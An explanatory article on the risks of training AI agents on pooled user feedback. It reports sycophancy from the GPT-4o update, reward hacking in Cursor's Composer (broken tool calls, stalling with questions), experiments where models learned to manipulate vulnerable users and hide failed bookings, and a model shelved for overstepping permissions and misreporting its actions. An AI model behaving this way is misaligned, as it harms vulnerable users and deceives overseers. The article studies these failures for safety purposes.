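# Risks to safety and values when AI agents learn from the pooled feedback of many users and organisations

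## How an agent learns from many users at once

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser, a booking system or a programmer's files, to work through a task in several steps. Users of a released agent produce evidence about it when they rate its answers, correct its mistakes, and keep or discard its work. Some developers combine this evidence from many users into pooled feedback, which they use to change one system that all of those users share. A contributor is any person or organisation whose ratings or sessions go into the pool, knowingly or not.

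Pooling feedback lets an agent use what a few people have learned to improve for everyone. It also gives each contributor some influence over what strangers' agents do. Contributors want different things, a few may deliberately give misleading feedback, and a habit that suits one firm can spread to another and do damage there. An agent's standards can also shift over many updates without anyone deciding to change them.

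In these systems, the operator (the company or team that runs the pool) repeatedly collects feedback, combines it across people, updates something the users share, and sends the update to everyone. The next round of feedback comes from use of the updated agent.

The software company Cursor runs a fast version of this loop for Composer, its model for writing and editing programs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current model, turns the users' responses into numerical rewards, and adjusts the model to earn more reward. It then runs tests to catch regressions and releases the new version if the results are good.

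*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs the same loop without changing the model. The system collects trajectories from several users. Each trajectory is the full record of one session: the request, the agent's actions, the tools' replies, anything the user said back, and the outcome. An evolver, also a language-model agent, then uses these trajectories to rewrite a shared set of written instructions. It needs the full record because most of the failures it is meant to fix are procedural, such as calling two tools in the wrong order, and don't show in the final answer.

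### Explicit and implicit feedback

Feedback is explicit when a user states a judgement, with a thumbs-up, a star rating or a typed correction. It is implicit when the operator has to infer the judgement from behaviour, such as accepting an edit, abandoning a task or repeating a request. Some papers use "implicit" more broadly. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, count everything that users type in the conversation as implicit, including corrections. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, apply the term even to a heart emoji that a user deliberately attaches to an answer.

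Explicit feedback is easier to interpret, but users give very little of it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers in the sample exchanged about 36,000 turns with the assistant and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. On Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues found that roughly 0.1% of messages received a heart. Operators therefore look for other signals. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of each follow-up prompt and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of interactions. Most of these signals were negative. The classifier agreed with human labels three times out of four.

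Implicit signals are more plentiful but harder to interpret. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a user asked for prompts to design a phone wallpaper, received a list, and sent the same request again with only the word "Best" added. An operator can guess that the first list disappointed the user, but can hardly tell what was wrong with it. Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that in one of their two datasets, many of the prompts that led to positive feedback were attempts to get past a model's safety training, and users encouraged the model when it complied.

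Users can only judge what they can see. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small models each night on attempts that a separate classifier had accepted based on users' reactions. In a customer-service benchmark, the simulated customers could not check whether the agent had done the job. The classifier read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. This figure comes from small models and simulated customers, and real customers will differ. The problem is more general, though, since even a better classifier cannot recover information that the customer never had.

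### From judgements to a reward

Before user feedback can change a model, the operator has to turn it into numbers. If the signal is simple, a formula written by hand is enough. Cursor's autocomplete, Tab, proposes an edit that the programmer accepts or ignores. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give the example of a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance therefore earns 0.15 and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so training pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the chance exceeds 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated. The model trained with it makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher acceptance rate.

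No formula can measure whether an email is tactful or an explanation is clear, so operators train a reward model, which learns from people's judgements to score outputs. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow requests, then collects comparisons in which people choose between two answers, trains the reward model on those choices, and finally adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. This process, called preference tuning, makes the kinds of answer that people rated up more likely and the kinds they rated down less likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

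The standard reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry formula. Give answer a the score r_a and answer b the score r_b. The probability that a person prefers a is then

P(a beats b) = 1/(1 + exp(r_b − r_a))

Suppose that a scores 1.5 and b scores 0.5. The exponent is −1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the model predicts that a wins 1/1.37, or about 73%, of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both scores leaves it at 73%.

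Training runs the calculation the other way, from choices to scores. For each comparison, the reward model incurs a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks a and 1.31 if the person picks b. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average penalty. When 73 people out of a hundred choose a, the best gap between the scores is the logarithm of 73/27, very nearly 1. The gap is the same whether all hundred people found the choice close or 73 firmly preferred a and 27 firmly preferred b, because the formula includes only the answers' scores and not who judged them.

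### Where the lesson ends up

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience (2026)* divides a deployed agent's state into the model's weights and whatever else persists between tasks, such as memories or skills. For pooled feedback, it helps to treat skills and memories separately, so that a lesson can be stored in three places. The weights are the billions of numbers inside the model, and feedback changed them in both Composer and the GPT-4o update of April 2025. A skill library holds written instructions for particular kinds of task. A shared memory holds separate entries, such as facts, preferences or notes on past sessions, which an agent looks up when they seem relevant.

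Skills need more explanation. Many agent products use Agent Skills, an open format that Anthropic first developed. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder with at least one file, SKILL.md, which must give a name and a description and then sets out instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts that the agent can run, reference documents and templates. An invented skill for expense reports could look like this:

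```
---
name: expense-report
description: Builds a monthly expense report from receipts.
  Use when the user asks to file or check expenses.
---
1. List the date, supplier and amount on every receipt.
2. Convert foreign amounts at the rate on the card statement.
3. Run scripts/check_totals.py. If the totals disagree,
   stop and ask the user.
4. Round each amount to whole euros.
```

At the start of a session, the agent loads only the name and description of each skill. It reads the full instructions when a task matches the description, and opens scripts and other files as needed. So if the description is too broad, the agent will apply the skill to tasks that its author did not have in mind.

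| Store | Who can read the lesson | How fast it spreads | How easily it is undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Nobody directly; the operator infers it from tests | With the next model version, which for Composer can be five hours away | The operator can restore an older version, but loses everything else learned since |
| Skill library | Anyone with access to the files | With the next synchronisation, which in SkillClaw happens overnight | The operator can delete or restore a file; copies, and skills derived from it, may remain |
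| Shared memory | Anyone with access to the entries | As soon as another user's agent retrieves the entry | The operator can delete an entry; summaries made from it may remain |

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of how agents keep information between sessions, points out that a written lesson and a change to the weights may carry the same know-how, but an operator can delete, trace to its origin or roll back only the written lesson. None of the reviewed systems that learn by changing their weights could link a behaviour to the specific update that caused it and reverse that update alone.

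Developers still have a good reason to update an agent's weights, because this can work better than giving it a memory. *Sleep-Time Training (2026)* describes a method that converts an agent's daily trajectories into weight updates while its user is idle. The method outperformed memory-based alternatives at three model sizes, and it kept 96.3% of its performance when prompts left out all hints of the user's preferences. Weight changes apply to every answer, so the agent doesn't have to look up the right memory entry at the right moment.

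Written text does not guarantee control either. Somebody has to read it, and in SkillClaw the whole process runs in the background, where users don't see it. Even someone who reads a skill cannot be sure how an agent will use it. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same knowledge either as one long file or as one short file with supporting documents. With the second layout, agents opened an average of 3.85 skill files per session instead of 1.18, and passed 17 more of 410 trials. Most of the field has also not built ways to undo changes. Ding and colleagues found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works they coded. Deletion often removes an entry from one index but leaves the summaries drawn from it in place. In a memory that many people share, a surviving copy can keep affecting what the agent does for somebody who never saw the original.

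### Why developers pool

Suppose step 4 of the expense skill began with one user who twice rounded the agent's figures by hand. That user's finance department may reject cents, or the user may simply like tidy numbers. Two corrections from one person don't show which explanation is right. If people at thirty unrelated firms make the same correction, the fix is more likely to be general than personal, but if nobody else makes it, the step should apply only to that user. Ma and colleagues argue that a single user "rarely generates enough signal" to separate a general improvement from an idiosyncratic fix. Comparing different users' successful and unsuccessful sessions with the same skill shows where it works and where it fails.

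A single user rarely gives enough explicit feedback for an agent to learn from. At the rate that Nam and colleagues recorded, the average developer would give one rating about every four months. Jackson and colleagues also report that Composer's training signal is so noisy that progress appears only with large batches, which no single programmer could supply. Pooling also means that each user's agent doesn't have to rediscover the same workaround.

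An agent can learn from one person, and *Sleep-Time Training* reports gains for personal agents that lasted over consecutive days. But a shortage of lessons can limit this learning. In Kongsilp's simulated shopping task, nearly all the lessons from the most careful classifier were correct. For two weeks, four of the five models that learned from it stayed close to models trained on true outcomes. By day 60 those four had fallen to the level of models that judged their own work, apparently because there were too few correct lessons.

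Pooling feedback gives an agent more data and reduces random error, but it does much less to correct errors that contributors share. If a thousand customers thank an agent for refunds but none can see whether the money went through, their thanks are no better evidence of success than one customer's, though they look far more convincing.

### Contributors, operators and recipients

Learning from pooled feedback involves three parties. Contributors are the users who supply the evidence the system learns from. The operator decides which evidence counts, what to reward and who gets the update. Recipients are the users whose agents then behave differently. Contributors and recipients overlap, but most recipients had no part in any given lesson.

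The three differed in Han and colleagues' work at Meta. The contributors were the users who gave hearts to that 0.1% of messages. Their hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and were often a warm way to end a chat. Meta, the operator, chose hearts as a signal because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and for safety, both built on hired annotators' judgements.

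The version with the most weight on heart reactions collected 28% more of them in a live test, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Its tone became bubblier for everyone, including people who wanted a plain answer, and when optimised too far, the model began ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The model that predicted hearts also gave proper refusals lower scores, since people seldom send a heart in response to a refusal. Meta left those examples in the data and relied on the safety model to outweigh them, thereby overruling some users' feedback on behalf of other people.

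Organisations can differ as much as individuals do. Cursor's team is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, or for kinds of work with unusual coding patterns. A model trained on everyone's pooled feedback may learn behaviour that is wrong for these groups.

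## Live user ratings as a training signal: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's model. Its training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI described the incident in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice from the week of the withdrawal, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer post of 2 May. Neither gives numerical reward weights or test results, so we know the outline of the incident but not its exact causes.

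The fault is called sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, define it as inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses a claim, a preference or a self-assessment that it should correct, qualify or resist. For example, a model is sycophantic if it confirms a wrong sum because the user seems proud of it. The definition specifies inappropriate agreement because agreeing is right when the user is right, although researchers often measure sycophancy simply as agreement with the user.

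OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

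### How a new reward weakened the old one

OpenAI trains an update on examples of good answers, then adjusts it to score higher on several reward signals. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects what the model learns.

An invented example shows how a new signal can change the outcome even if nobody touches the old one. Let the total reward be a weighted average, with weight w on user ratings and 1 − w on the main signal. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on ratings. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The totals are

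candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The candid answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as w is below one third. At w = 0.2 it scores 0.74 against 0.66, and at w = 0.4 it scores 0.68 against 0.72. Above one third, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though the main signal still rates the candid answer higher by the same margin as before.

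The example also shows why testing changes separately can mislead. Suppose w starts at 0.2 and two teams each propose a change that adds 0.1. Either change alone leaves the candid answer just ahead, at 0.71 to 0.69, but both together put the flattering answer ahead. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before combining them. The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among others, and each had looked beneficial alone. The company's early assessment was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales" once combined, and that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably amplified the shift, but neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so they have not been shown to be the sole cause.

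Memory is another suspected cause, and there is independent evidence for it. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points when a profile that matched the user came directly before the user's message.

Sycophancy can also come from earlier training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training, on three sycophancy benchmarks. Before preference tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. These models learned from fixed datasets, so the result doesn't rule out live ratings as a cause of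 sycophancy. But it does fit OpenAI's explanation, because if a model picks up a habit of agreeing from its earlier training, a developer can bring the habit out by weakening whatever was restraining it.

### Why more ratings don't remove the error

Pooling averages out the raters' random errors but not the ones they share, and a simple model shows how much difference that makes. Write a single rating as

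rating = q + b + e

where q is what the answer deserves, b is a lean that the raters share, and e is an error particular to that rater, equally likely to go either way. If σ is the typical size of e, the average of n independent ratings has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n. As n grows, the second term goes to zero and the first stays put.

Suppose 60% of users would give a flattering answer a thumbs-up after checking its advice, but 70% give it one immediately, without checking. With a hundred ratings, the typical sampling error is about 4.6 percentage points, so the operator might well see 66% or 74%. With a million ratings, the error is about 0.05 points, so the operator sees almost exactly 70%. That figure is still ten points too high, but the small sampling error makes it look reliable.

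The strength of the shared preference for agreeable answers depends on who is rating them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human preferences. They then calculated how far the share of comparisons won by the more agreeable answer exceeded the share won by the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points among hired workers who chose the more helpful answer (Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset), 8.6 among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. In all three, the most common result was a tie.

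The margins differ from these averages in the cases that matter most. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, it was also about twice as large in high-stakes conversations (16.3) as in low-stakes ones (7.8). Of the three sources, Chatbot Arena is the most similar to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because its voters are ordinary users who pick whichever response they like. An operator who wants a smaller b can change who rates, which conversations they see and what they have to judge, but collecting more ratings from the same button will not reduce it.

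A bias towards agreement can do harm even when the raters are mostly right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that in a dataset full of valid claims, people may reward agreement for good reasons, but the model may still learn that agreeing earns reward in general.

### How the update passed each release check

OpenAI put the update through several checks, and each let it through for a different reason.

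**Offline evaluations** run a candidate model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results for the April update generally looked good. OpenAI had researchers working on mirroring and emotional reliance, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. A sycophantic model can do as well as any other on a mathematics problem that includes no user opinion for it to agree with.

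A bad result in OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release. But most of these tests covered direct harm by a malicious user, whereas sycophancy harms users who mean well. OpenAI was also expanding its tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block releases.

Before each launch, expert testers at OpenAI spend time talking to the new model, which the company calls "vibe checks". Some testers of the April 2025 update reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, even though the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

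In an A/B test, a small number of users get the new model and the operator compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

An A/B test is normally a good way to catch a model that does well on test questions but disappoints real users. This one, however, counted thumbs-up ratings, which training had already rewarded and made more likely. In the notation above, the reward and the test both measured q + b, so comparing them could not reveal b. The test could catch a model that failed to please users, but a good result was as consistent with more flattery as with better answers. An average can also hide harm to a few users, for instance if a model has learned to manipulate the most susceptible.

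The timing of the feedback made the problem worse. In its first account, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who likes being told to resign may rate that advice differently a month later, after the test has ended.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and A/B tests, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's post, considered the company's biggest mistake to be giving the test results more weight than the testers' concerns. That is a fair criticism of the decision, but the testers had not identified the problem either. Delaying the release would have helped only if someone had used the time to find out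 what "off" meant.

OpenAI reports no deliberate attack on the ratings. Honest users can produce this failure by pressing the thumbs-up when an answer pleases them. OpenAI was also watching user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend when it recognised the fault.

### Cursor's faster loops

Cursor trains its coding models on users' live reactions far more often than OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which had received five major updates in roughly a year. Tab, Cursor's autocomplete, handles over 400 million requests a day, and Jackson and colleagues report that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. Cursor moves quickly because its training method needs reactions to the current model's own suggestions, and once the weights change, the old reactions are to a different model's suggestions.

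Jackson and colleagues report that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. An edit that a programmer keeps is better evidence than a thumbs-up, because the programmer has usually kept it after at least some use. But most feedback reaches Composer within an hour of the edit, which is too soon to reflect problems found months later, such as a security flaw.

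Composer also learned to earn reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor had been discarding sessions that contained a broken tool call, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail at a task, and the failure didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by scoring broken calls as bad examples.

The second case was subtler. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. It began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor had deliberately set no penalty in Tab for making no suggestion, so that the model would hold back poor ones, but a similar exemption in Composer led the model to avoid work that the user wanted. Without a correction, Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

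Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users who need their work done will object, and each failed trick becomes a kind of bug report. As they note, this depends on the reward truly capturing what users want. The reward in the GPT-4o update did not, because many users liked the fault and their ratings therefore didn't reveal it.

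A short cycle lets an operator correct a mistake the same day. But OpenAI needed about two days after the full release to be sure that something was wrong, and in that time a five-hour cycle could produce nine more versions, each trained on reactions to the one before. Cursor has to rely on its tests before each release to find the problems that users' reactions don't reveal.

### Release checks after April 2025

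In its first account, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, to use training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy, and to let more users test models before release. It also planned to offer several default personalities, since with so many users "a single default can't capture every preference". A choice of personalities would accommodate differences in taste, but it would not correct an error that nearly all users share.

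In its second account, OpenAI also said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It promised to give spot checks more weight, to announce even subtle updates with their known limitations, and in some cases to add an early "alpha" test with volunteers. Of these changes, the sycophancy tests do the most to avoid judging a model by the same user approval it was trained on, because they measure something else. Volunteers may spot a problem early and describe it in words, but they may also enjoy flattery as much as other users do.

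By September 2026 OpenAI had moved part of this checking earlier. Its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had to pass an alignment evaluation before the company's own staff could use it. OpenAI also monitored full trajectories, including the model's written reasoning. One new test checked whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. *How we measure alignment* (2026), which OpenAI published in December, describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. It also covers the limits of each method, including that a model may realise it is being tested.

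On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy, but fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about its work. The newspaper also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose its actions accurately.

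This time OpenAI let poor results on behaviour outweigh improvements elsewhere, which it had failed to do in April 2025. But Jain was describing a different problem, an agent that oversteps its permissions and misreports its work, and she did not mention sycophancy or user ratings. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will now hold back a model because of how it behaves, but it gives little indication of whether the company's tests would catch another error that users like.

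## Training on simulated users, a few of whom are easily manipulated

The April 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered users in general, and OpenAI recognised the fault within days. A model that behaves badly with only a few users would be much harder to catch. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) first showed that training on user feedback can produce such a model. They use "feedback gaming" to mean earning good ratings by means that harm the user, and call a user "gameable" if such means work on them. The experiments used small models and simulated users, so they show that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

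### How the experiments worked

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Williams and colleagues also tested three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights, and found similar harm. They trained the models in four settings, at first only with users who were easily manipulated.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
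|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on an action | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
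| Political questions | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 different openings for these conversations. Another model then played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. This was Llama-3-8B-Instruct again in three settings, but GPT-4o-mini in the advice setting because Llama's reactions there were not realistic enough.

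After each round, the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They trained the model on both with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a form of preference tuning that needs only examples labelled good or bad, rather than pairs of answers to the same prompt. The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising.

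Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to do it unnoticed.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Many real people would object to such advice, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Each user had a short profile, like the notes a chatbot with memory keeps. The profiles of vulnerable users suggested they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and gave good ratings to sensible advice.

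Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful urges, while behaving well with everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the vulnerable share shrank. In one demonstration, two users differed only in their character traits, and the trained model responded harmfully only to the gullible one.

Some invented ratings show why training leads there. Suppose independent users give honest advice an 8 and encouragement a 2, while vulnerable users give honest advice a 4 and encouragement a 9. The average ratings are then

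honest with everyone: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92

encouraging with everyone: 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14

honest with most, encouraging with the vulnerable: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02

The model sees the user's profile before it answers, so it can learn a different response for each group. This gives the third policy, targeting, the highest average score, although honesty would easily score highest if the model had to treat everyone alike. Targeting raises the overall average by only 0.1 points, but it raises the average within the vulnerable group by 5 points, however small that group is. A smaller group gives the model fewer examples to learn from, but at a service with 500 million weekly users, 2% is still 10 million people.

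Any profile detail that correlates with the ratings can serve as a cue, so removing the word "gullible" from the profiles would not solve the problem. In one variant, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles described vulnerable users as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that an explicit sign of gullibility may make a safety-trained model more careful at first.

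In another variant, half the users were vulnerable and both groups had identical openings, so the model could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. With the invented ratings above, encouragement has the higher expected rating when the chance that the user is vulnerable exceeds 6/11, or about 55%. A model that acts on such odds will sometimes mistake other users for vulnerable ones and harm people who never rewarded the behaviour.

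In security research, a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers. An attacker usually plants it, but here the model learned one from ordinary ratings, through the same process that would teach it to adapt its tone to each user.

### Why average safety scores hide the harm

Suppose a model behaves harmfully in every conversation with the vulnerable 2% and in no others, and that all users talk to it equally often. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations will find about two bad ones. The chance of finding none is 0.98^100, or 13%, and the reviewer would need to read about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Two bad conversations in a hundred also look like occasional lapses. The model's average safety score would be 98%, although its score for the vulnerable group would be zero. The reviewer would see the pattern only by sorting the conversations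 by type of user.

Standard tests can miss the harm because their questions don't contain the cues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on vulnerable users. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model.

Asking the model to explain itself did not help much either. The researchers had a model trained with 10% vulnerable users write out its reasoning before answering. When it encouraged something harmful, it almost always argued that this was for the user's own good. One simulated user had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared losing his job. The model reasoned that he needed a small dose when his profile was gullible, but planned to warn him about relapsing when his profile was more independent.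 The training had never involved written reasoning, yet the reasoning had changed to fit the behaviour that earned good ratings. However, the prompt pushed the model very hard to explain its motives, and such explanations may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

### Two remedies that sometimes backfired

The researchers first tried continuing safety training alongside the user feedback, using examples from two public collections of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. This reduced harmful behaviour only slightly, even when those examples made up three quarters of the training data. It improved the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, however. In the therapy setting, a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked, although the model was still encouraging harmful behaviour.

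The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini judge the training conversations and discard the harmful ones. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and it failed in two ways.

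In the booking setting, the judge missed subtle deception, even though the researchers had let it see the tool's error messages and told it explicitly that hiding an error from the user was deceptive. The filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to discourage users from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the trip. Customers discover a false confirmation when they turn up without a ticket, but they may never learn that the tool failed if the model talks them out of the trip.

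In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them. Those that remained were borderline cases the judge had accepted as harmless. If the slightly more encouraging answer keeps getting the better rating, the model can learn from mild examples to be more encouraging than any of them. So a filter that checks each conversation separately can miss a trend across them.

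A judge can still help find overt harm after training. But it has to examine conversations like those the model was trained on, with the same kinds of user, and outside evaluators usually don't have such conversations.

### Would real users have the same effect?

Simulated users may exaggerate the problem. Williams and colleagues concede that some of their settings are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and users who take the harmful step in the advice setting always enjoy it. They did not run an experiment with real users, which would have been expensive and, for conversations about addiction or violence, ethically difficult.

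The researchers reply that the result doesn't require typical users to behave like the simulated ones. A small minority who sometimes reward harmful answers can be enough, as the experiment in which only 2% of users were easily manipulated shows. They also point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human annotators' feedback led models to mislead the annotators about factual and coding questions. Annotators should be harder to exploit than users, since the model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer.

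This is a good answer to the claim that the effect could not happen outside a simulation, but it is little guide to how strong the effect would be. The simulated users rated every answer, and their profiles gave clear cues. Real users rate very few answers. At the 0.6% rate that Nam and colleagues found among Google's developers, a million answers would produce only about 120 ratings from vulnerable users if they made up 2% of the total, and many of those ratings would be about harmless subjects. A large service could still collect enough ratings, but the signal would be much weaker than in the experiments.

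Later evidence from real users supports the premise that people sometimes approve of answers that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for signs that the conversation could distort a user's beliefs or that the user had handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

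Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs with the chatbot's help. They were well below average when users had acted on its advice or sent messages it had written, often because those users said they regretted doing so. An operator can therefore use ratings to detect only harm that users have noticed.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 interactions. This is not a real-world equivalent of the 2% of simulated users, because vulnerable people are not necessarily easy to manipulate. But a random check can easily miss a group this small, because at that rate 72% of random samples of 100 interactions would include none with these signs.

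The same researchers tested whether a reward model trained to value helpful, honest and harmless answers would favour risky answers. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts and let the reward model choose among them. Stronger selection barely changed the share of risky answers. So this reward model lacked the strong preference for risky answers that raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it also did little to filter them out.

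Meta's experiment with heart reactions trained a model on real users' approval. Han and colleagues found the largest increases in hearts in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Replies containing "bye" tended to attract hearts, and their share rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, which is a mild form of feedback gaming. The team didn't compare types of user, so the results don't show whether the model treated vulnerable people differently.

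A later simulation suggests that the harm may not stay confined to a small group. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained models on conversations with a mix of ordinary and biased users. Having 10% biased users was enough to make a model more dishonest on standard tests. Such scores can be noisy. In another of their experiments, which mixed bad examples into ordinary training data, one model's deception rate varied between 21% and 31% with no steady trend as the share of bad examples changed.

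### Models that respond to what the grader rewards

Williams and colleagues' models learned which answers each kind of user would reward. Researchers have since asked whether training also makes a model more responsive to what it has learned about its grader, the process that scores its answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader behaves the same way as one that follows the developer.

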